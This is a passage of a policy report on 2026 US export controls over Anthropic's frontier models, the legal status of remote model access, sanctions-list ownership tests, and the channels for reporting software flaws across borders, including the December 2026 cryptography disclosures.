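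Lutnick then relaxed it in two stages. On June 26 he exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the partners as US organizations. The exemption let a Russian engineer at an approved American company use Mythos 5 again, but not a Korean engineer at Samsung in Seoul.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement and gave no criteria for doing so, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Legion, which Spencer Fane represented, dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments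 on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing rules on which items need a license. In this case it used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China.

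Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

- **Military intelligence.** The EAR, the main US export regulations, let the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.

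The military-intelligence provision fits the worry about foreign vendors well. A Chinese security company with Mythos 5 might have to use it for its government, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department's finding a factual basis. But the provision applies to particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. An order limited to China, Russia and a few similar states would have been much easier to defend.

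The emerging-technology provision isn't limited to particular countries, but the four House members asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the act requires before a technology is identified as emerging. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he argued that an "is informed" letter doesn't need one. Even if that is true, the department may still have had to consult other agencies before treating the models as an emerging technology.

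### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Sending controlled technology to Moscow is an ordinary export, and showing it to a Russian on a work visa in Boston is treated as a "deemed export." US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the deemed export rule. When a model runs on an American server, whether either rule applies depends on what the user receives.

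The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's server and gets back a reply, but the model's weights never leave the server. Sending a Chinese vendor a copy of the weights would very probably be an export of technology. It is much less clear whether sending only replies would be one.

The government's own past statements weaken its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of software as not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology isn't a release unless the technology is revealed. Even FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls on China, argued that BIS had no authority to require licenses for remote use of advanced chips and that Congress needed to grant it.

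The government could respond that users can copy a model through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with compiled object code, from which a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code. The EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export despite that risk, so it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export, though those users don't receive the model's object code either.

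The government's better argument is that the model's replies can themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for building an attack tool, sent to a hacker in Moscow, might well qualify. It wouldn't matter that the model stayed in the United States, because the information would have left the country.

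This argument supports a narrower order than the one Anthropic received. Most replies from Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate out the dangerous ones to justify blocking them all. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this. The letter also applied to the models, not to particular kinds of reply, and didn't identify which controlled items the replies would help someone develop.

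The government's claim that all foreign use of a hosted model is an export looks weak, though its claim that some of the model's replies are exports is plausible. If only those replies count, a provider could reduce its legal risk by restricting what a foreign vendor may ask, but if all use counts, the vendor would need a license however tightly the provider limited its account.

### Remote access since June

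Neither Congress nor the Commerce Department has settled the question. In January 2026, before the June order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use of an item when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that the department doesn't already have this power.

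The Senate version is narrower. According to PolicyRisk, it covers training AI models that enable offensive cyber operations, access to tools designed mainly for such operations, and the use of surveillance tools to violate human rights. The controls would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed them. The second category may not include Mythos 5, since Anthropic attributes its models' hacking ability to general skill at coding. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* still says the bill could change how BIS interprets its powers over AI models.

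The Senate does not appear to have passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Sen. Banks' office, named three bills likely to go into the Senate's annual defense bill. All three concerned chips or chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act wasn't among them.

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that covers chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers need a license for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Because the license requirement applies to the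 chips, the department didn't have to decide whether using a model remotely is an export.

The department could therefore send another letter like the one in June. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the White House's voluntary process for releasing models. A developer that wanted to give a Chinese vendor access would be wise to ask the department first, even if its lawyers were sure it didn't need a license.

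### The Entity List and the SDN list

A foreign vendor can also be on a list of restricted companies. The two that matter most work differently.

An exporter needs a license to send most companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, including Huawei, nearly anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even ordinary software that could go to other Chinese companies without one. The list generally doesn't stop Americans from talking to a listed company or buying from it.

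The Treasury's SDN list is much stricter because it bars services as well as goods, with an exemption for informational materials. The Treasury's Russia sanctions also ban certain cloud-based services, so a Russian vendor that isn't on the list may still be unable to buy some hosted software from Americans.

Many foreign vendors are on neither list, and a vendor's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence that the government trusts it. As of July, the Commerce Department hadn't added a company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites.

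### How ownership is counted

A listed company may own dozens of subsidiaries that aren't on the list. For years, the Commerce Department treated these subsidiaries as separate companies if they were legally distinct from the parent. An exporter didn't need a license to send them items just because the parent was listed, unless the exporter knew the items would end up with the parent.

The department tried to close that gap on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) explains that the rule extends the restrictions to any company in which listed companies hold a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* notes that the rule resembles one the Treasury already applied to companies owned by parties on the SDN list.

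The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year, and in exchange China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Trade talks about rare earths therefore partly determine whether an American may send a patch to some Chinese subsidiaries.

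Anthropic's ownership rule and OpenAI's geographic restriction apply on top of these government tests.

Suppose a Singapore company makes routers. A holding company in Shenzhen owns 45% of it, a company in Beijing owns 5%, and investors in Singapore own the rest. The Beijing company is on the Entity List. The holding company isn't, but a Shanghai manufacturer that is on the list owns 60% of it.

The Shanghai manufacturer owns 60% of a holding company that owns 45% of the router maker. Under the Affiliates Rule, the entire 45% counts because the manufacturer owns at least half of the holding company. Beijing's 5% brings the total to exactly 50%, so the rule would apply. The rule doesn't multiply the 60% and 45% stakes, which would give 27%, or 32% with Beijing's share, well below the limit.

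| Test | What triggers it | Result for the router maker | Result if the holding company buys 1% more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List, with the Affiliates Rule suspended | The company itself is listed | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Affiliates Rule, if it returns | Listed companies own 50% or more | Restricted | Restricted |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Parties on the SDN list own 50% or more | Not restricted, since none of the owners is on that list | Not restricted |
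| Anthropic's terms | Companies in unsupported regions own more than 50% | Eligible | Barred |
| OpenAI's published terms | The customer is outside the supported countries | Eligible | Eligible |

The router maker could thus be eligible for Anthropic's models in December and restricted under US export law in January without any change in its ownership. Conversely, if an unlisted company in Shenzhen bought the whole business, the router maker would pass all three government tests but fail Anthropic's, which depends on where the owners are, not on whether the government has listed them.

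### What Americans may send a listed vendor

An American security firm that finds a flaw in a listed company's product could help in several ways. This table gives a cautious reading of the law for each, assuming the firm has no special license.

| What the firm sends | Company on the Entity List | Company on the SDN list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published information | Allowed | Generally allowed |
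| A private flaw report | Allowed for Huawei within limits, uncertain for many others | Uncertain, but safest as an unpaid warning |
| A patch | Allowed if published, may need a license if private | Generally allowed if published, risky if custom-made |
| Paid help | Some advice is allowed, but software and technology may need a license | Prohibited |
| Access to a hosted model | Disputed | Very probably prohibited |

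**Published information** is the easiest case. The EAR generally don't cover information and software that anyone can get, and sanctions law has a similar exemption for informational materials. Considering export controls alone, publishing a flaw in a router might therefore be legally safer than telling its maker privately. But publishing a flaw before there is a patch is often the worst choice for the people who own the product.

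**A private flaw report** benefits from two exclusions in the EAR's controls on hacking technology. One is for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. The other is for cyber incident response, which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for handling it. Both exclusions apply to technical information, so they more clearly cover a written description than a working attack tool.

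But these exclusions remove information from only one category of controlled technology. The Entity List can also restrict more ordinary technology, and License Exception ACE generally can't be used to avoid those restrictions. A lawyer could argue that a short description of a mistake in the vendor's own code isn't controlled technology. That argument is probably right for a sentence saying that a login page accepts an empty password, but less certain for ten pages on how to redesign the login system.

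In August 2020 the Commerce Department added a permanent exclusion to Huawei's entry on the Entity List. It lets people tell Huawei about security flaws in its products when this is part of research needed to keep existing networks and equipment secure. An American firm can therefore report a flaw in a Huawei base station without a license, as long as it sends only information about the flaw. Most other companies' entries have no such exclusion.

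Whether a firm can send a vulnerability report to a company on the SDN list depends on whether the report counts as informational material or a service. The Treasury's regulations generally limit the exemption for informational material to material that already exists, so a report that the firm finished before contacting the vendor is safer than one that the vendor requested. Follow-up is riskier, because helping the vendor's engineers understand the flaw can resemble consulting. Lawyers already disagree about how this distinction applies to open-source software, as the removal of Russian maintainers from Linux showed.

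The firm can publish a patch for open-source code. A private patch for a closed product is software, so sending it to a company on the Entity List may require a license, and it isn't clear that Huawei's exclusion covers it. The firm could instead describe the repair in words and let the vendor write the code. Paid help raises the same problem, because an engineer fixing a listed company's router will find it hard to avoid handing over software or technology.

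The June dispute matters most for **access to a hosted model**. If BIS's older opinions are right, export law doesn't clearly stop Anthropic from letting a Chinese company on the Entity List use Mythos 5. Anthropic's own terms do prohibit it, so people who want such companies excluded are relying heavily on a private company's policy, which it could change without Congress's approval.

If some replies count as technology, the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure may cover those that go to the people responsible for the repair. A reply telling an unlisted router maker about a flaw in its own router would fit that description, but one about a competitor's router would not. Limiting a vendor to its own code would then reduce the legal risk as well as the danger of misuse.

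Selling access to companies on the SDN list is almost certainly a prohibited service. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials, which would exempt them from many sanctions, but the case ended before a court considered the argument.

The same uncertainty could affect defenders abroad. If a German phone company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a router made by a listed Chinese company, and the model's reply counts as American technology, passing the details to the manufacturer might require an American license. The phone company could lose days getting legal advice while attackers look for the same flaw.

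The Commerce Department could fix much of this by giving every manufacturer on the Entity List the same exclusion that Huawei has and stating that the exclusion covers patches. The Treasury could issue a general license for unpaid reports of flaws and the technical discussion needed to repair them. Neither step would give a foreign vendor access to the tool.

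## Whether warnings still cross borders: FIRST, CVE numbering and national response teams

Even if the law clearly allowed an American firm to report a flaw to any foreign manufacturer, the firm would still have to find the right person to contact, and that person would have to believe the message. Security teams built international channels to solve both problems. They designed these channels for a modest number of reports between organizations that trusted each other, but AI models find thousands of flaws.

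### FIRST and its suspensions

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) was founded in 1990. Its members are the teams that deal with break-ins and software flaws at companies, governments and research groups. TechNode (2019) listed Cisco, Google, Apple and Alibaba among them. Members get a directory of vetted contacts and a way to exchange threat information. If a hijacked server in Brazil attacks a Korean bank, the bank's team can look up whom to call.

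FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019 on legal advice after the United States changed its export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, was plainly unhappy and argued that everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders.

US law hadn't cut off all security help to Huawei. The law firm Goodwin (2019) said that a temporary license issued that May allowed software updates and patches for existing Huawei networks, initially until August 19. A company with one patch to send can use a license like that, but a forum whose members trade technical information every day can't easily check each message against it. The later exclusion lets Americans report flaws to Huawei, but it doesn't cover general membership in a group that shares threat data.

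The suspension applied to one company. It didn't affect Alibaba or CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, which had joined FIRST in 2002.

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. In a letter, FIRST told Kaspersky ICS CERT, Kaspersky's response team for industrial systems, that the suspension was temporary. The team replied that the decision undermined trust between experts and the principle of impartial cooperation across borders (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022). CovertAction Magazine, which is strongly sympathetic to Moscow, also lists RU-CERT and FinCERT, which handles attacks on Russian banks, among the suspended teams.

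This was a much bigger loss than Huawei's suspension, because it removed national contacts along with companies. A Polish bank that traced stolen money to a Russian server could no longer reach FinCERT through FIRST. Kaspersky still reported flaws to Apple and Google after 2022, so a well-known company can do without FIRST. A small Russian manufacturer with no public security contact would be harder to reach.

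### How a flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the numbering program with money from CISA. The program lets other organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign numbers for an agreed set of products, usually their own.

The Hikvision camera flaw of 2021 was handled in the usual order. A researcher in Britain reported it to Hikvision in June. Hikvision, which is a CNA, confirmed it and assigned the number CVE-2021-36260. It released a patch in September and published the flaw's details. Customers' scanning software could then use the number to look for affected cameras.

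A CNA decides whether a report describes a real flaw, how many CVE numbers it needs and when the official record appears. It can't stop the finder from publishing, and the finder can appeal a refusal to the organization that supervises the CNA. Chinese CNAs have included Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua, Alibaba and Xiaomi, while Russian ones have included Kaspersky and Yandex. Because the CVE program is separate from FIRST, suspension from the forum doesn't end a company's right to assign numbers.

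The CVE numbering system includes many of the manufacturers that the AI companies exclude from early access. But it does little to get flaws repaired, since the public record normally appears when a patch is ready. Until then, the number only identifies the flaw in private discussions between the finder and the vendor.

The CVE program may also struggle with volume. It published about 40,000 records in 2024, and by November 2026 Anthropic's models had flagged almost as many suspected flaws. Many of those will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but the count covers only one company's scans of one kind of software.

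The program also depends on one government's budget. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. CVE numbers have continued to be issued since then, including one for a Chrome flaw that OpenAI reported to Google in 2026. The near-lapse gave other governments a reason to want their own systems. The EU's ENISA opened a European database in May 2025, but it takes much of its content from CVE records and so wouldn't fully replace them.

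### What comparisons of the Chinese and US databases found

Recorded Future's 2017 study of the Ministry of State Security's database also found that flaws appeared there an average of 13 days after becoming public, compared with 33 days for the American database. A defender who read Chinese would therefore have learned of most flaws sooner from the Chinese database. The exceptions were some of the most severe flaws, which the ministry had probably held back.

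In early 2018, Recorded Future rechecked the 268 flaws it had flagged as published suspiciously late. The database's operators had since changed the publication dates of 267 of them, so the delays were no longer visible.

These comparisons are more than eight years old, and the American database has had a serious backlog since 2024, so neither average is a good guide to 2026. The altered dates still matter because they show that a government's database is poor evidence of when that government learned about a flaw. A finder that reports to a Chinese vendor should keep its own dated record, perhaps by publishing a hash, as Anthropic does.

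### How national response teams exchange reports

National teams can also contact each other directly. If a German company gets no answer from a Chinese router maker, it can ask Germany's national team to write to CNCERT/CC, which can press the manufacturer in Chinese and with official authority.

CNCERT/CC has a fairly wide set of partners. It belongs to APCERT, an Asia-Pacific network of response teams that was founded in 2003 and also includes teams from Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. APCERT keeps contact points for its members and holds an annual drill. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams have had a separate agreement since 2011. That cooperation has survived years of political disputes in the region.

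Most of this traffic concerns attacks that have already begun, such as a fake banking website that the Japanese team wants its Chinese counterpart to take down. Sharing that information is fairly safe because the attackers already know about the site. Reporting an unpatched flaw to CNCERT/CC is riskier because its partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. A team in Tokyo or Berlin that does so may be informing Chinese intelligence.

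In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that their national response teams would regularly exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. After Russia seized Crimea the next year, Washington suspended the working group that was part of the arrangement.

In May 2024 the United Nations opened a global directory of government contacts, where each country can list a diplomat and a technical team. CovertAction Magazine complained that the United States and its allies had blocked Russian proposals for such a directory and wanted to use FIRST instead. The directory gives rival states a way to contact each other, but the team contacted has no duty to repair anything.

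### Warnings that led to repairs

In most documented cases where a warning passed between rivals and led to a repair, one organization wrote directly to another without needing a government to pass the message on. An Alibaba Cloud engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about the Log4j flaw. Kaspersky told Apple about the flaws exploited in Operation Triangulation and Google about the Chrome flaw. The Hikvision report went the other way, from Britain to China.

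Public cases of national response teams warning each other are much harder to find, possibly because the teams rarely publish their correspondence, whereas researchers and security companies like to publicize what they discover. There is better evidence that the direct channel works, but this doesn't mean the official ones never do.

Governments can still discourage direct reports, as China's industry ministry did when it penalized Alibaba Cloud over Log4j.

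### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The most important recent warning came from outside these channels. In a statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company had independently discovered that certain cryptographic methods used for internet security are weaker than experts had thought. Both made the discovery while testing models they had not yet released. The problem lies in the mathematics, so it affects every product that uses these methods, whatever country the product comes from.

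Both companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses.

On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, which outside experts judged impractical, on some of the mathematics behind the newer methods. Two days later the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to those methods because of private disclosures by AI companies. The two announcements were unrelated, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, but many people assumed they were about the same research.

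| Who | What they learned | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government | The findings | From Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to call the discovery new and valid | From its US partner, through classified channels |
| Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle | A briefing | Before or around the time they signed a joint statement |
| Everyone else | Advice to move to the newer methods | From public statements |

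The third row comes from 凤凰网's *AI突破令现有加密标准面临更早威胁，NSA与科技巨头紧急呼吁升级* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The United States and Britain are the only governments publicly known to have had details by December 5. Britain received them in secret, so other close allies may have too. There is no public sign that anyone briefed China or Russia.

Outsiders had to guess what had been found, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their guesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods behind today's web encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. According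 to the Financial Times' sources, the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

Chinese readers also had to infer the threat from the wording of American statements, which is a poor way for a country's defenders to learn about it. In *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 胡 (2026) noted that the statements used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries," and concluded that more than one company had found something and that Anthropic's published papers didn't cover everything. The joint statement supports both conclusions.

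The visible response in China and Russia in the first few days was press coverage. 新华社, China's state news agency, relayed the NSA's warning on December 3 in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026). Writing on a Russian security news site, Antipov stressed in *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом* (2026) that Western agencies had confirmed the discovery without identifying the ciphers at risk.

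The United States and China may have been preparing a government channel for such news. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an agreement with China on a communication system that would include an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. A reporter asked China's foreign ministry in September to confirm the agreement, according to 北京日报's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Four days later, a ministry spokesperson said China was willing to stay in touch through the two governments' AI dialogue and other channels, as Sina reported. These reports do not establish that the hotline was working by December.

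### Whether withholding the details was right

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. No single vendor can repair a weakness in mathematics, and replacing the affected methods will take years. Publishing the attack now would expose every system that still uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

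The remedy, post-quantum cryptography, is also already public, so a bank in Shanghai can start using it tomorrow without knowing which older method is weak. In that sense the warning crossed borders, because anyone could read it and act on it.

Acting on a vague warning takes more work and carries more risk. A bank that knew which method was affected could replace that one first. Soghoian worries that organizations without that detail will rush to replace everything and break important systems. He also points out that NIST, the American civilian standards agency, said very little and that most academic cryptographers stayed silent, so American defenders outside the small group that got briefings had the same problem as Chinese ones.

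The other objection is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. It has warned that attackers are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. American and British intelligence agencies could do the same to China, with a better idea of which messages will become readable. China's national standard for digital signatures, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Russia's standard uses elliptic curves too. If Valsorda's guess is right, both standards might share the weakness, depending on whether the attack works on curves in general or only on particular ones.

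Someone in Beijing could fairly call this the American version of China's two-day rule, since the government heard first and helped decide what everyone else would learn. But the companies apparently chose to report, whereas China's rule is compulsory and covers every flaw. The US government also told the public to move to safer methods within months. Still, American officials will now find it harder to object to Chinese vendors telling their government first.

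A vague public warning would not work for routers. Everyone could respond to the NSA's warning because a safer alternative already existed. If an American security firm announced only that a popular Chinese router had a serious flaw, it would show attackers where to look without telling the manufacturer what to fix.

### Which channel could carry flaws in quantity

| Channel | What it does best | What it lacks |
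| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct report to the vendor | Delivers full details to the people who can write the patch | A known contact at many small manufacturers |
| FIRST | Finds a contact and vouches for the sender | Russian and Belarusian members, after the 2022 suspensions |
| CVE record | Tells customers everywhere which flaw a patch fixes | Any role before the patch in most cases |
| National response team | Presses a silent vendor and warns many users at once | In China, separation from State Security |
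| UN directory or AI hotline | Carries one urgent message between governments | Engineers and a process for repairs |

Reporting directly to vendors is best for large numbers of flaws, because it spreads the work among them and lets the finder control the pace. Suppose a scan finds 600 flaws, spread evenly across the products of 30 Chinese manufacturers, and each manufacturer can repair two a month. The repairs will take ten months no matter how the finder sends the reports.

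If the finder sends each manufacturer two reports a month, the Chinese government will know about at most 60 unpatched flaws at a time. Over ten months, that comes to 600 flaw-months, where a flaw-month is one month in which the government knows about one unpatched flaw. If the finder gives CNCERT/CC all 600 flaws on the first day, the government will know about 600 in the first month, 540 in the second and so on down to 60, for a total of 3,300 flaw-months. The government gets five and a half times as much opportunity to exploit the flaws, and the owners don't get their patches any sooner.

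The slower method leaves the finder holding hundreds of unreported flaws in the meantime. If attackers start using one of them, the finder should report it at once.

Some manufacturers will ignore or distrust an unexpected email from an American company. A response team in a third country could help reach them. Japan's team, JPCERT/CC, is a good candidate because it already coordinates flaw reports between finders and vendors and works with China's CNCERT/CC through APCERT. It could look for a contact at the manufacturer and vouch for the American finder without passing on the technical details. It would need more staff to do this for hundreds of flaws a month, and the AI companies whose models find the flaws could reasonably pay for the extra staff.
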